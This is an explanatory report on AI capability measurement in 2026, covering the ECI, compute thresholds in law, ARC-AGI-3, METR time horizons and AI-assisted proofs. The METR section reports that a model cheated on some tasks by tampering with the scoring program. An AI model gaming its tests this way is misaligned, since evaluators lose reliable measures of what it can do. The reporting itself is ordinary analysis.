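Epoch AI had tested the acceleration more carefully in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. A flexible curve can always fit old data well, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the early data, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

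The evidence for acceleration was strong on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study can't establish whether the pace rose once or is still rising.

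WeirdML was the exception because a single straight line predicted it best. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of rate hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. Progress may not have sped up as much in fields where nobody can check answers automatically.

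### When the acceleration began, and whether it is real

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, seems to contradict the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration. It found that the index's growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before o1's release. The 90% interval for that date, March 2023 to August 2024, also ended before the release.

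The method probably explains most of why the analysis dates the change as early as April. It required the slow and fast trend lines to meet, so it could not show a sudden jump. If progress jumps and accelerates at the same moment, the only way to draw a continuous line through the later points is to start the fast segment too early. Epoch AI's two newer lines, extended backwards, cross in about February 2024. The method would therefore be likely to give an April date even if the change came in September. The cause of the change is still uncertain, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer written reasoning within the same few months.

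A more basic objection is that equal steps on the ECI may not represent equal gains in capability. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Stretching one part of the scale could create or remove a bend in the curve. The essay also suggests that a shared flaw in measurement could explain the acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon, since people choose benchmarks with existing models in mind.

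Two models released in February 2025 partly answer the first half of this objection. Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out three days later and did not use long reasoning, scored 137.6. Stretching the scale can change the size of that difference but not which model scored higher, so reasoning models had moved ahead on these benchmarks. The worry about which benchmarks go into the index is harder to answer. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's own version of the ECI probably contains more coding tasks, and an index with more of them could show a different rate.

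The faster rate may also be temporary. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Developers could increase reinforcement learning compute very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but not indefinitely. The index had not slowed by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored within a point of the line.

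### Why lawmakers counted training compute

Reasoning models are a problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models need oversight. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explains the original case for these laws in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Models had become more capable fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute, and dangerous abilities seemed most likely to appear in the most capable models. A law could therefore use a compute threshold to regulate the few models that might be dangerous and leave the rest of the industry alone.

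Training compute is also easy to calculate in advance. For an ordinary language model, it is roughly 6 × the number of parameters active for each token × the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A developer knows these numbers before training starts, but can't test the model's abilities until the model exists.

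| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Report information about the model | Rescinded |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
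| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar, with independent audits of large developers | Signed in July 2026, audits from 2028 |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and pose a systemic risk, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California has two tiers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP has the duties in the table. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it at least once a year.

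### Equal training, unequal ability

Suppose two developers each train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold. One model answers a hard problem in 500 tokens. The other reasons for 50,000 tokens before answering, using about 100 times as much inference compute.

Research cited by Ord suggests that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much training compute. A hundredfold increase is two such steps, so it is equivalent to 9 to 100 times as much training compute. The second model would then perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is well above the European threshold and, at the upper end, above the American ones too. But the law treats the two models identically, and both are exempt from the duties that the threshold triggers.

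The estimate applies only to problems that reward long thinking, and performance often stops improving after inference compute has grown several hundredfold or several thousandfold. Real models nevertheless show a similar effect. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by training V3's base model further, which raised total training compute by 18%, from about 3.4 to 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI, a gain that would have taken about a year at the old rate.

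The table below compares Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with Epoch AI's scores for six models. Some of the compute estimates are rough.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.2 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 133.1 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.7 | No | No |
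| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 146.9 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.1 | No | No |

Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored within a point of Grok 4 with less than 1% of the training compute. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model when OpenAI released it, yet the central estimate of its training compute is below the threshold California enacted the next month. The estimate is uncertain enough that GPT-5 may have been above the threshold. Even so, this is a clear case of training compute no longer tracking the danger.

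Reasoning explains only about half of R1's lead over GPT-4. R1 scored 13.5 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the training compute, but V3, which doesn't reason at length, had already scored 6.9 points higher with a sixth of it. Better data and training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute every year. Even without reasoning models, a fixed compute threshold would eventually have missed a growing number of capable models.

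The threshold also catches more models every year, including some that are no longer exceptional. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, or tenfold growth every 20 months. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in July 2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Smooth growth was enough to cause both errors, so this case gives the two-step argument little support.

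### Thresholds as a filter

Ord's own example is more extreme. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times as much inference compute and perform like a model trained with 10^27. Such a range was already possible, since OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Few users could afford this for every question. But someone who wanted help with a chemical or biological weapon might need only a few very good answers, and could spend heavily on each.

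Developers could also avoid training thresholds deliberately. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for producing a frontier-level model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model that has already been trained, and relying on unusually heavy inference. None of the regimes that the paper reviews imposes a duty based on inference compute. Such a duty would be hard to add, because a model's training compute is fixed, while its inference compute depends on what each user asks and pays for. Someone who downloads an open model can choose how much inference compute to use without telling the developer.

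In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training-compute thresholds as a first filter, used only to select models for the closer examination that establishes how dangerous they are. Ord largely agrees that thresholds are still useful. He described the threat to them more strongly in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025, but by October he had concluded that they need not be abandoned. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from longer reasoning, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold.

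This defence works much better when a filter selects a harmless model than when it misses a dangerous one. Assessing a harmless model wastes some of the developer's time, but a dangerous model that the filter misses might never be examined by anyone outside the company. The defence is therefore convincing for a model like Grok 4, but a filter that misses Kimi K2 Thinking needs to be paired with a second way of selecting models.

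The filter also works only if compute figures are accurate. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, authorities in the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on what developers report and have no independent technical way to check it.

### Hidden progress during training

Developers can also use inference during training, and Ord thinks this could make progress look more abrupt from outside. His example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained in three repeated steps:

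1. The program plays against itself, using a long search to choose better moves than it could find at a glance.
2. Training teaches the program to predict the results of the search, so that it can play nearly as well without searching.
3. The improved program searches again, and the search now finds better moves still.

Within 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it could play at a professional level without search. A similar process for language models would let them do with little compute what now takes long reasoning, but as of October 2025 Ord had not seen any laboratory do this successfully, and he thought the process might stall quickly.

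If it worked, the compute would count as training compute and could push the model over the European threshold. But oversight under the EU AI Act starts only when a developer places the model on the European market. A company could improve a model many times in private and release only the final version, so progress that was gradual inside the company would look like a jump to everyone else.

Using more inference compute after release has the opposite effect. If the first human-level systems need enormous amounts of computation for each task, they may cost more than human workers. Policymakers could then see these systems demonstrated before many firms had reason to use them.

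### What could replace the threshold

Ord considers a lower threshold for reasoning models. A law could cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, and also any model above 10^24 FLOP trained for long reasoning. This would include R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. But regulators would have to define that kind of training, and the lower threshold would go out of date just as the higher one has.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly than training compute does. Regulators would judge a model by what it can do with a large inference budget, however its developer trained it. But testing can't begin until a model is finished or nearly finished, and someone must first decide which of the many thousands of models to test. High training compute could still be one of several reasons to test a model, along with high benchmark scores.

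The size of the developer is another possible criterion. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of individual models, and Ord thinks that the risk of hidden progress strengthens the case for this. A rule for companies can cover models they use only internally, but it can miss a small company with an efficient model, which is the kind of developer that better training methods help.

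California's revenue test doesn't solve this problem because it applies only to developers that have already trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. A company with $1 billion in revenue but no such model has no duties as a frontier developer. The law does require the large companies it covers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, goes further towards regulating companies. According to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, its full licensing scheme would apply only to developers with very large revenues and AI spending. Tam reports in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that no federal proposal for mandatory rules had become law by November 2026. A voluntary scheme under a recent order by President Trump has no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide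 which models it covers.

European officials have more room to adapt than American states. Article 51 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office could therefore bring a model like R1 under the stricter rules without new legislation, while California's legislature would have to amend SB 53. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models also requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risks.

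## ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizon

A capability test is useful only while it can tell models apart and resembles the work people care about, which limits such tests even though they look like the natural replacement for compute thresholds. In 2026, new models became too capable for two of the best-known tests. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games, the best score went from below 1% to nearly 100% in less than six months. METR's time horizon rose until METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably.

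### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how quickly a system learns something new. Each task is a small game on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. In one public game, the player moves a block through a maze in which certain squares change the shape or colour of a key. The player must make the key match a lock before running out of moves. People can solve all the games without special knowledge.

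The score depends on how many actions the player needs as well as on whether it wins. Under the rule that ARC Prize used at launch, an unfinished level scores zero and a finished one scores

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum, where the human figure comes from people playing for the first time. If a person needs 20 actions, a model that needs 40 scores 25% and one that needs 200 scores 1%. A model that presses buttons at random until something works therefore earns almost nothing, even if it wins in the end.

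In March, the best model on ARC-AGI-3 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% according to the revised figures ARC Prize published in April. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

Squaring makes late progress look faster than early progress. A model that goes from using ten times as many actions as a person to five times as many gains 3 points, while one that goes from twice as many to the same number gains 75. If Opus 5 and Astra had finished every level using a constant multiple of the human number of actions, that multiple would have been about 1.8 for Opus 5 and 1.3 for Astra. Real scores also include unfinished levels, so these multiples are only illustrative, but they suggest that the step from 30% to 63% could reflect a fairly modest gain in efficiency. Exact-match scoring can similarly turn a small gain in accuracy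 per token into a large gain in score.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model during a test.

A long game produces more material than a model can easily keep track of, since every move adds another picture of the board and more of the model's own reasoning. The harness determines what the model keeps, summarises and loses. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model. Its Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its developer's own features for managing this material, which in Astra's case were designed by OpenAI. A model that loses its notes on what a blue square does has to use more actions to find out again, and extra actions sharply reduce the squared score. This is probably how better memory alone could raise a score so much.

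The harness added 37 points, more than the 33-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 on the Standard harness. Anyone comparing scores from two dates therefore needs to know that the harness was the same, or they may mistake a better harness for a better model.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it is the better guide to whether one model has improved on another. The higher figure better reflects what people can do with the model, since they don't have to use the neutral software outside a test. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities should therefore care more about the best harness available, and should expect a model's abilities to grow after release as people write better harnesses.

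OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). The test covers rapid learning in small, self-contained games with a definite way to win. A perfect score is impressive evidence of that ability, but it does not show whether the same system could run a research project for a month.

### No earlier trend to jump from

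Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months. This resembles the sudden jump that the two-step argument predicts, but the benchmark began in March 2026, so there is no earlier rate of progress to compare it with. Its designers also chose games that existing models failed, so every new version starts near zero, whatever the pace of AI progress.

The nearest thing to a trend is the rise of about 30 points in the four months from March to July, or 7.4 points a month. At that rate, the next 32.5 points would have taken 4.4 months. They took about six weeks, arriving by September, so Astra was roughly three months ahead of that trend. Even this small lead means little, because a percentage score can't rise at a constant rate for long before it reaches 100.

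The ECI shows no comparable jump. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 for Epoch AI's, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Progress at one company may still be speeding up. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled within a year, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ARC-AGI-3 can't confirm or rule out such a speedup.

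### From success rates to a time horizon

METR's time horizon does have an earlier trend, which is much of why it is influential. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up.

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure because it is hard to tell what an ordinary benchmark score means in practice. They express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, in human working time. The method has four steps:

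1. Skilled people carry out the tasks, and METR records how long they take. The tasks range from operations that take seconds to research engineering that takes many hours.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the success rate falls as the human time increases.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

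The curve has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. The model may finish a one-hour task in two minutes, or use far more computation than a person could check.

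| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Most of these rounded values come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* update (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. This trend break began at roughly the same time as the one in the ECI. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

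The largest single step on the chart was also small by AI Impacts' standards. Opus 4.6 doubled the record of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. At the slow rate of 196 days per doubling, that much progress would have taken a little over six months. The discontinuity was therefore about four months, compared with the ten-year minimum AI Impacts uses.

METR's time horizon still grew faster than one expert expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative. She had correctly extended a smooth curve but had given too much weight to the slower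 of its two recent growth rates.

### Five tasks of sixteen hours or more

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if its tasks include some that the model usually fails. As Lee explains, the easy tasks set a lower limit on a model's ability and the hard ones set an upper limit. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its upper limit became very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval was about 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress, so the estimate could not show whether AI progress had sped up.

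METR had tried to prevent this in January 2026 by enlarging its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raising the number estimated to take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. But only five tasks took 16 hours or more, so solving one more of them changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, enough to move a model from below 50% to above it. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are often guesses, because METR has timed fewer people on them.

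METR reported in a research note (2026) that by March the results had become more sensitive to how they were analysed. Correcting one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. Joel Becker, a member of METR's technical staff, had already said that the group was "increasingly nervous about the measurements", in a Sky News report republished by Coast FM as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that level were unreliable.

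OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed another weakness in June. In some apparently successful runs, the model had cheated, which can mean tampering with the program that scores a task instead of doing the work. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those runs. The lowest and highest figures are more than four doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress. Longer tasks would not solve this problem. METR scores each run as a success or a failure, but a run in which the model breaks the test doesn't properly belong in either category, because it shows that the model is resourceful without showing that it could have completed the task.

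Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, thinks the talk of a broken chart is exaggerated. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that models have run out of tasks only at the 50% success level. The existing tasks leave plenty of room at 80%, and more at 95%. He also thinks that a measure that accepts failure half the time leaves out the main weakness of these systems, their unreliability.

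METR publishes a useful 80% horizon, but very high reliability is difficult to measure. A model that succeeds 95% of the time has about a one in three chance of passing 20 different tasks without a failure, so a perfect result on 20 tasks can't establish 99% reliability. Establishing that would require hundreds of varied tasks of each length. The tests would also have to be nearly faultless, because one broken task in every 50 would limit even a perfect model to a score of 98%.

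### A longer scale and a different one

METR published a new suite with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on reporting by The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, the record rose from 12 hours to 40 between February and September, doubling every four months as the earlier trend predicted, although the two values come from different suites.

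Extending the scale becomes more expensive each time. Paying two people to do each of ten 160-hour tasks, about a month of work per task, would cost $480,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumes for skilled labour in another study. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to 160 in about 13 months, and METR would then need tasks that take most of a year. The models being measured would go out of date while people were still working on the tasks.

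METR has therefore also tried measuring money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* describes the resulting "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it. METR tested the idea on a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% speedup cost about $2,500 in human labour.

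Six AI models then tried to improve on an already highly optimised record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Models can't reach the top of this kind of measure as easily, because further improvement is usually possible, but a single competition can't represent AI research as a whole. METR also considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

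The November suite also includes tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon of a working week therefore describes the best models' performance on tasks whose answers can be checked, and would be misleading as a measure of their general abilities.

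### Success rates inside OpenAI

Evidence from real work came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* estimated how often coding agents completed the tasks that the company's researchers gave them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* updated the figures in November.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
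| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, but well below what METR's chart might lead people to expect. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should complete a three-hour task nearly always if the curve is steep, and about 84% of the time if *b* is 1.

Success varied even more with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives results for broader categories between August and October: agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks, and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

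OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). Researchers who learn what agents are good at will give them more of it, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same, but those who come to trust agents may give them harder work, which lowers it. A task can also count as a success when people had to intervene, as they did in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the September data, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

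### Sixteen minutes or sixteen hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart and the models' ECI scores were 41 times his figure for Google and 33 times his figure for OpenAI. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the chart predicts.

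METR's account of its tasks explains part of the gap. METR describes them on its tracker as cleaner than real work, and agents do worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes further differences that METR acknowledged from the start. The tasks don't involve working with other agents, rarely require careful use of limited resources, and seldom penalize mistakes. The people METR timed were also competent programmers without special knowledge of each task. Naam notes that an expert might finish up to ten times faster, so a task rated at ten hours on METR's scale could take a researcher at OpenAI one hour.

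One reply to Naam is that a constant gap only delays the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, so agents would do in mid-2028 what the chart suggests for late 2026. Naam anticipates this reply, which is why so much depends on his claim about slower growth. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check, using METR's curve and treating the two groups of tasks as lasting about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

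1. In March, the two success rates fit a curve with *b* = 1. The 50% horizon was about 50 minutes and the 80% horizon about 13 minutes.
2. In October, they fit a flatter curve with *b* = 0.66. The 50% horizon was about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon about 16 minutes.
3. The 50% horizon therefore grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%.

The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so their close match with Naam's estimate is partly luck. Still, the calculation shows how both sides could be right. The 50% horizon at OpenAI was growing almost as fast as METR's, from a much lower level, while reliable performance on short tasks hardly improved. The calculation also counts against Witkin's view that METR's measure provides almost no meaningful information, since the growth rate was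 roughly similar on real work.

The flatter curve probably means that human time had become a poorer guide to difficulty. Agents that complete 35% of tasks lasting much or all of a working day still fail 20-minute tasks more often than they should if length were the main obstacle. This suggests that some short tasks need something that agents lack. OpenAI's employees mention research judgement and code quality. The difference between 79% for monitoring and 25% for certain kinds of programming also suggests this, although those tasks may differ in length too.

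Naam's figures also leave out the value of partial help. In an OpenAI survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. An agent that fails at half its assignments can be very useful to an expert who quickly notices the failures. It is much less useful as a replacement for that expert, which is what forecasts of fully automated research require.

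### Full scales and wrong measures

METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure further progress, and ARC-AGI-3 had almost no room left on the harness that gave Astra 99.9%. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, reached its ceiling in the same month. Even steady doubling of the time horizon would have exhausted METR's suite, and METR's staff could see the limit approaching months in advance. ARC-AGI-3 gave less warning because a score near zero gives little indication of how close models are to succeeding. But models were bound to reach its ceiling eventually, and on the Standard harness it could still distinguish better models from Astra.

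The gap between METR's tasks and ordinary research is a more serious failure. People often read the chart as a measure of whether AI could do a job, but it was based on how long humans take to finish clean, checkable tasks. This reading would have misled them at any speed of progress, and adding new tasks of the same kind would only have extended the error. METR's judgement tasks and OpenAI's records of real work address the problem better than a longer scale would.

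Here the wrong measure made AI look more capable than it was, but the error is smaller for some dangerous abilities. Breaking into a computer has a clear result, and an attacker can often try many times and needs only one success, so a 50% horizon may be more relevant than an 80% one. An agent too unreliable for an afternoon of research work could still find a serious flaw in a bank's software. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could do work that would take an expert days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The agents were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent, which would matter in an attack on a well-defended target.

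## AI results in mathematics and the 2026 warning about cryptography

Mathematics is one of the subjects where reasoning models have improved most. In 2026, AI's results in mathematics began to matter outside the field, because much encryption is safe only while certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve.

### From 5% to nearly 100% in fourteen months

FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI, which runs it, asked professional mathematicians to make the problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, resemble research. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no model had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

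The two scores come from different problem sets. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Such errors can lower scores, but they explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer, a model that solved 5% of the tier would have solved only about 9% of the answerable problems.

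### Who checked the proofs

FrontierMath tests whether a model can find an answer that somebody already knows. A new proof has no answer key, so someone has to check the argument itself. Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean FRO develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative supports Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

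In September, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts by the same model. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude, the company's model.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs at which it equals 0. These zeros are closely linked to how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis states that all of them, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised hypothesis, which extends the statement to a wider family of functions.

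| Result | Who checked it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Other mathematicians, in part | Seems correct, but not fully vetted |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean, for many of them | OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative | Certified on 21 November, prize undecided |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude, in Lean | Outside the scope of that certificate |

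The assessment of the Navier–Stokes proof comes from Head Topics' *Levent Alpoge claims Claude AI helped prove Riemann Hypothesis, pending verification*, and the certificate comes from IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) claims that none of the year's famous AI proofs has been verified. That is true of the Riemann hypothesis proof only if verification means mathematicians have read and understood the argument.

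The Navier–Stokes result is also a doubtful measure of what AI can do independently. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents after hearing that rivals were close to a solution. One rival, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, said OpenAI had taken the same route he and Alpöge were following with AI tools. Some critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which the company strongly denies.

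### What Lean does and does not guarantee

Lean guarantees that a conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions. No human referee could provide that guarantee for Alpöge's proof, which runs to about 17 million lines and would take more than 46 years to read at 1,000 lines a day.

But Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one that people wanted to prove. In November 2025, an AI system from the company Harmonic solved a version of Erdős problem 124, which had been open for over 30 years, and a proof checker confirmed the result. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) explains that Paul Erdős had discussed the problem in three papers but left out an important condition in two of them. The AI had proved the version without this condition, which is easier because it follows from a known result.

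This risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis, which was there long before Alpöge had a proof, so he and Claude couldn't have adjusted it to suit their argument. According to IBTimes Australia, two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement, and separate programs then checked the proof.

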